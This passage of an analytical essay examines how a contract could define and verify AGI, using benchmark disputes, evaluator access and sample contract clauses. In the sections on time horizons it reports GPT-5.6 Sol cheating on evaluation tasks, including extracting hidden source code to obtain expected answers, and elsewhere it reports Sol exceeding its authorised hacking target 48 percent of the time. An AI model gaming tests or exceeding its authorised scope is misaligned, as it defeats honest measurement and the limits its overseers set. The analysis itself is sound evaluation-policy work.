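In the bottom row, OpenAI gets $4 billion whether or not it has built AGI, so the clause is only a bargaining chip. Legal costs give both companies a reason to settle. If a trial costs each of them $200 million, OpenAI prefers any settlement above $3.8 billion and Microsoft prefers any below $4.2 billion.

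In April 2026 the two companies switched to dates and a cap, although OpenAI had never declared AGI. This fits the theory but only weakly confirms it, because Amazon's $50 billion had also changed the companies' circumstances, and companies rewrite even verifiable contracts when circumstances change.

The model also assumes that both sides know the truth, which is doubtful for AGI. Altman and Nadella reportedly disagreed about how close OpenAI was to it. If OpenAI thinks it has a 70 percent chance in court and Microsoft thinks OpenAI's chance is 10 percent, OpenAI will want at least $6.8 billion and Microsoft will offer at most $1.2 billion, so they will probably end up in court.

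Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that unverifiable facts need not be a serious problem, because a contract can offer each side choices that only an honest party would want to make. Their solution works best when both sides are sure of the facts and each knows the other is sure, and two companies that disagree about what AGI is can't use it.

### What evaluators see and the public doesn't

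Developers keep their strongest models private for months, and outside evaluators mostly test models already on sale. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* against treating its published results as a complete record of the most capable models. A contract can solve part of this problem by giving an evaluator access before release. The evaluator may then know whether a condition has been met but still be unable to show anyone else the evidence.

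For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had deep access to the company while it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the evidence could have helped other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This is a useful safeguard, but readers still have to trust METR about much of the rest.

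The redactions matter because Anthropic has a written threshold on this subject. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold. Anthropic meets it when its AI capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

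An outsider can't easily tell who is right, even though the threshold is numerical and METR, an independent evaluator, had months of access. METR found that progress in the year to October 2026 was about twice as fast as in the year before. But the threshold compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI was much help, which may not be the previous year's rate. METR also judged that AI was probably the main reason progress was still so fast, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

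Most evaluations involve less access than that. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before Anthropic released it in September. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR didn't try to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. METR said OpenAI's review had changed none of its conclusions, but it warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

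Evaluators can still find flaws in a company's argument despite these limits. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small and questions too coarse. METR could judge Anthropic's argument without private access because Anthropic had written it down. OpenAI and Microsoft never published an argument that any system was or wasn't AGI under their contract.

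### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The developer can also influence how its model takes a test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. An AI model plays by answering a long series of requests, and it retains nothing from one request to the next unless the harness, the software around it, carries information over. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports results for two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which carries over only the notes the model saves, and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

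If the October 2025 agreement had defined AGI only as a score of 85 percent on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI would have declared AGI by citing the 99.9 percent result, and Microsoft would have responded by citing the 62.7 percent result. Both results are for the same model and come from the organisation that runs the test.

Each company would have had a decent argument. Microsoft could have quoted ARC Prize, which believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. That harness also treats every developer's model alike. OpenAI could have said that it's unfair to make a model forget its reasoning between moves, because people don't. It could have added that customers use Astra with the features OpenAI built for it. OpenAI's argument seems slightly better for measuring what the product can do, but the Provider Adapter is worse for verification, because testers can't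 read the reasoning it preserves.

ARC Prize also ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The choice of cut-off determines whether the level matters.

| Cut-off in the clause | Standard harness (17.5% to 62.7%) | Provider Adapter (96.7% to 99.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Passes at three of the six settings | Passes at all six |
| 60% | Passes only at the maximum setting | Passes at all six |
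| 85% | Fails at all six | Passes at all six |
| 99% | Fails at all six | Passes only at the "high" setting |

More reasoning effort doesn't always raise a model's score. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 percent with no reasoning effort and 17.5 percent with a little. With the Provider Adapter, its best score came from the third-highest setting. A clause requiring "maximum effort" would therefore not always produce the highest score, and a party that wanted a low score could choose a setting that produced one.

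The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the higher figure as OpenAI's own and the lower one as the benchmark's. The headline is unfair, because ARC Prize ran both tests and intends to report both kinds of result from now on. The article also reports that OpenAI revised five of its published figures for Astra after the launch, so a contract clause that relied on a developer's own figures would need to specify their date.

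ARC Prize tested Astra in another harness that let it write and run its own code, and Astra built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. The roughly 500 members of the public who had tested the games had no such tools. ARC Prize therefore treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A clause that required a system to "outperform humans" would have to specify whether results achieved with such tools count.

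### Measuring AI by the length of a task

A test scored as a percentage has a maximum score, and models reach it. METR's time horizon has no maximum in principle, because it is measured in time. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and security tasks, and records how long they take. It then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50 percent.

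A contract could define AGI as a system with a time horizon of 40 hours, one working week. In June 2026, METR got three very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| How METR treats attempts in which the model cheated | Time horizon | Does Sol reach 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | No |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | Yes |
| Counts them as successes | More than 270 hours | Yes |

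METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Even under METR's usual rule, the plausible range ran from 5 to 40 hours, so lawyers on either side of a contract dispute could have used it to support their case.

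METR's usual rule is surely right for a contract, since nobody would want to pay for answers a model got by cheating. But someone has to decide what counts as cheating, and that decision can change the result from 11 hours to 270 hours. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

Changing the tasks also changes the results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test collection from 170 tasks to 228 and moved it to new software. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. Under a contract with a three-hour threshold, GPT-5 would have gone from failing to passing without any change to the model. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. A contract that required retesting an old model might therefore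 be impossible to carry out.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could change a time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 10 hours could be anything from about 4 to 23. The doubling time of time horizons hardly changed in this analysis, which makes the trend much better evidence than any single figure, but a contract needs a single figure.

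Equal steps on the scale may not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks get barely harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 minutes to 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A contract that released money at every doubling would pay the developer for some doublings that were very easy to achieve.

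By May 2026, METR was also warning that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that these AI R&D capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR's update to its time-horizon plot added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. The original plot had shown time horizons doubling every four months.

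At that rate they grow eightfold in a year, so even a test with room for an eightfold improvement can measure the best models for only a year. Each replacement costs more than the last. To time people on a 270-hour task, METR would want to hire more than one professional and would have to pay each of them for almost seven weeks of work.

Test answers also leak. Once a task is on the internet, developers may train on it without meaning to, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answer. Keeping the tasks private helps, but *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can still do well on private tasks because it trained on many public ones of the same kind. This is hard to call cheating, since students prepare for exams with past papers, but it makes the score a poor guide to how the model would handle a new kind of task.

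### Passing a test and doing a job

An outsider who trusted every score would still have to work out whether the scores show that a system meets the definition of AGI. METR says that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks are mostly technical and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR's human testers also started each task with little context, like a new employee, and someone who had been in the job for years would often be faster. When METR had people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring, AI did substantially worse.

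Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap by comparing the task lengths that benchmark scores imply with those that OpenAI and Google reported from their own staff's work. Both sets of figures are for tasks on which AI succeeds 80 percent of the time. The benchmark figure was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. By that ratio, if benchmarks imply that a model can handle a 33-hour task, OpenAI's staff could rely on it for about an hour's work.

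The exact ratios are uncertain, because Naam inferred the benchmark figures from a general index of model ability and the companies' staff probably save their most awkward problems for AI. But even if he is wrong by a factor of five, the gap would be large enough to decide most disputes over a threshold. Outsiders would also be at a disadvantage, because only OpenAI and Google can collect the internal figures.

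METR's November tests included some work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Even so, the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". These ratings are the opinion of METR's researchers, who are good judges of an evaluation, but a company that stood to lose $10 billion would want other experts to judge the work too.

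OpenAI's GDPval came closer to ordinary work, but it left out most interaction between colleagues. The tests that are easiest to verify tend to be the furthest from the work in the 2019 definition. This is partly because developers can automatically reward a model for correct code or a correct proof, so models improve fastest at the tasks that are easiest to test.

### Five possible triggers

Contract drafters could replace AGI with a trigger that is easier to prove. The table rates five candidates. In it, "purpose" means the original purpose of the 2019 clause, which was to keep a very powerful technology out of an ordinary commercial licence.

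| Trigger | Clear in advance? | Provable to a court? | Hard to manipulate? | Fits the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cap on total payments | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Audited revenue | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Poorly |
| Broad battery of tests | Partly | With an agreed tester | Partly | Fairly well |
| Named narrow capability | Yes | With an agreed tester | Partly | Well for one danger, otherwise poorly |

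Anyone can check whether a fixed date has passed, but the date isn't tied to progress in the technology. Microsoft's current licence runs through 2032. It would cover AGI for at least four years if OpenAI built it in 2028, but would expire well before AGI existed if that took until 2040.

A cap on payments is nearly as simple to check, since both companies keep bank records. It suits a different purpose, which is to pay back an investor and then stop. The payer can reach the cap sooner by paying early, but the recipient is unlikely to object.

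Whether a company has reached a revenue threshold can depend on how it counts revenue, just as the answer for Astra depends on which of the two harnesses is used. Suppose a contract changes when OpenAI's annual revenue reaches $100 billion. OpenAI sells $80 billion of services directly, and customers pay another $22 billion through a cloud company that keeps a fifth of the money. OpenAI's revenue is $102 billion if it counts everything the customers paid, but $97.6 billion if it counts only what it received, so the contract changes only under the first method.

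Accountants have long-standing public rules for deciding which method of counting revenue applies, and an outside auditor who signs false accounts can lose a licence or face a lawsuit. AI testing has no such rules or penalties. An auditor can therefore verify revenue, even though the figure is open to argument. OpenAI could still reach the threshold a year early by shifting some sales from January to December, and a product's popularity would count toward the threshold as much as its ability.

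#### A broad battery of tests

The best-known proposal of this kind, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of an educated adult. The paper adapts tests that psychologists use on people, following a long-established model of human mental abilities. A system counts as AGI if it scores 100 points, 10 in each of ten areas: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed.

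GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Both models are well out of date, so the totals are more useful for understanding the method than for judging AI in late 2026.

A contract probably couldn't require 100 points, because one weak result in a minor test would block the trigger forever. If the parties chose 90 instead, a system could count as AGI with full marks in nine areas and zero in the tenth. For example, it might be unable to remember what a colleague told it the day before.

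*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses this weakness by penalising uneven results. One way to do this is to use a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and then takes a root, so a single zero makes the overall score zero.

| System | Ordinary total | Geometric mean, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks in nine areas, zero in one | 90 | 0 |
| 8.5 points in every area | 85 | 85 |

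Given the same test results, the first system wins under one rule and the second wins under the other. The parties would have to choose a rule before they knew which kind of system they would get.

Harnesses also complicate this kind of test. A developer can make up for a model's missing memory by feeding it old conversations with every request. Hendrycks and colleagues think this hides the weakness without fixing it, though a customer might not care. Aguilera Briones found that definitions of this type also don't state whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when somebody prompts it. The 2019 contract required a "highly autonomous" system, so this battery would have left half of the definition untested.

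The test battery still fits the ordinary meaning of AGI better than the other four triggers do. Its main practical weakness is that a court would have to trust whoever ran the tests.

#### A named narrow capability

Developers already set thresholds for particular capabilities. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, and METR concluded in June that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet it. METR didn't trust its own measurements of Sol, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI and on other scores OpenAI supplied. A contract would need firmer evidence. Hacking is probably easier to test than self-improvement.

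Suppose a commercial licence excludes any model that breaks into a named test network in nine out of ten runs, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, runs the test. The result would be clear, because a model either takes over the network or doesn't, and neither company owns the tester. This trigger also serves the safety purpose of the 2019 clause much better than the profit test did, because a system too dangerous to sell would meet this condition but fail the profit test.

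Even this test could be disputed. The institute might switch off the model's safeguards, leave the network undefended, or accidentally give the model too much access at the start. OpenAI could call the test invalid for any of these reasons if it wanted to avoid the trigger, so the contract would have to describe the setup and specify when the institute must rerun the test.

An outsider also has to be able to test the capability. OpenAI built its own test of whether a model would go beyond its permitted scope when given a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, while Astra never did. Those figures are clear, but Microsoft couldn't have proved them to a court unless OpenAI handed over the test.

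One objection is that hacking isn't general intelligence. A model that can only hack could meet the condition, and a developer could avoid meeting it by keeping material about cyberattacks out of the training data while making the model better at everything else. To cover several dangers, a contract would need several such tests, and it would still miss any danger the drafters hadn't thought of.

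### A sample clause

The following clause is meant to avoid the problems above. It combines ARC-AGI-3 with the Remote Labor Index, the collection of 240 freelance projects, so that a system has to handle both unfamiliar puzzles and paid work.

> (1) A "Capability Event" occurs when the Tester certifies that one Model has scored at least 85% on the ARC-AGI-3 Semi-Private set and at least 50% on the Remote Labor Index, using the versions of both tests that existed on 1 January 2027. (2) The parties jointly choose the Tester and share its fees equally. The Tester averages five runs of each test, uses ARC Prize's Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort for ARC-AGI-3, and scores an attempt as a failure if the Model cheats. (3) Within ten business days of a request by either party, the Developer gives the Tester 60 days' access to its most capable Model, released or not. (4) The Tester acts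 as an expert and gives both parties its reasons and complete records. A court may correct the Tester's reading of this clause but not its scores. (5) If the Tester cannot act, the parties appoint another within 30 days. If they fail to agree, the court appoints one.

Astra wouldn't have triggered this clause in September 2026, because the clause names the Standard harness, and Astra's score of 62.7 percent is below 85. Neither company could have disputed that. OpenAI and Microsoft could have had the same certainty in October 2025 by writing a few paragraphs, though with different tests.

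The clause could still go wrong in several ways. If five runs score 83, 84, 86, 87 and 84 percent, the average is 84.8 and the model fails, even though two of the runs passed. The clause doesn't limit the number of requests, so the developer can ask for another test the next week and hope to score higher by chance. Five runs of the Remote Labor Index also produce 1,200 projects for people to judge in 60 days, so the tester may miss the deadline.

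"One Model" could lead to the same dispute as the word "system" in the 2019 contract. A developer with one model that excelled at puzzles and another that excelled at freelance work could keep them separate to avoid a Capability Event, or offer both under a single name if it wanted the event. "Most capable" is also open to dispute, because two models can each be better at something, and at first only the developer knows what it has.

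The rule about cheating gives the tester more power than it seems to. After Sol, an expert's decision about what counts as cheating could easily settle the outcome, and paragraph 4 prevents a court from changing the scores. The losing party would say that the tester had misread the word "cheats", an error that a court may correct, while the tester's supporters would say that the dispute was about scoring.

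A contract can either fix the test versions or let the tester update them, and both options are bad. If the versions stay as they were in January 2027, developers will train models on similar puzzles for years, and by 2030 a pass may mean very little. If the tester may update them, it can change the outcome of a deal worth billions by adding tasks. METR's 2026 update, for example, would have changed whether GPT-5 met a three-hour threshold. The contract could require both parties to consent to any update, but whichever party the old version favoured would refuse.

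The clause could also work exactly as written and still produce the wrong verdict, because a system that solves unfamiliar puzzles and completes half of a set of freelance projects may still be useless as a nurse or an office manager. The public wouldn't learn much, because paragraph 4 gives the records only to the two companies. Publishing them would help outsiders check the verdict but would also reveal test answers and the developer's secrets.

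A backstop date would limit the damage from all of these failures. If the licence ends at a Capability Event or on a fixed date, whichever comes first, the companies can argue only about the time between the claimed event and that date. With $10 billion a year at stake, a wrong verdict would cost the loser $20 billion two years before the date, but about $830 million one month before it. The companies have less reason to sue as the date approaches, and on that date the licence ends without either having to prove anything about AGI.
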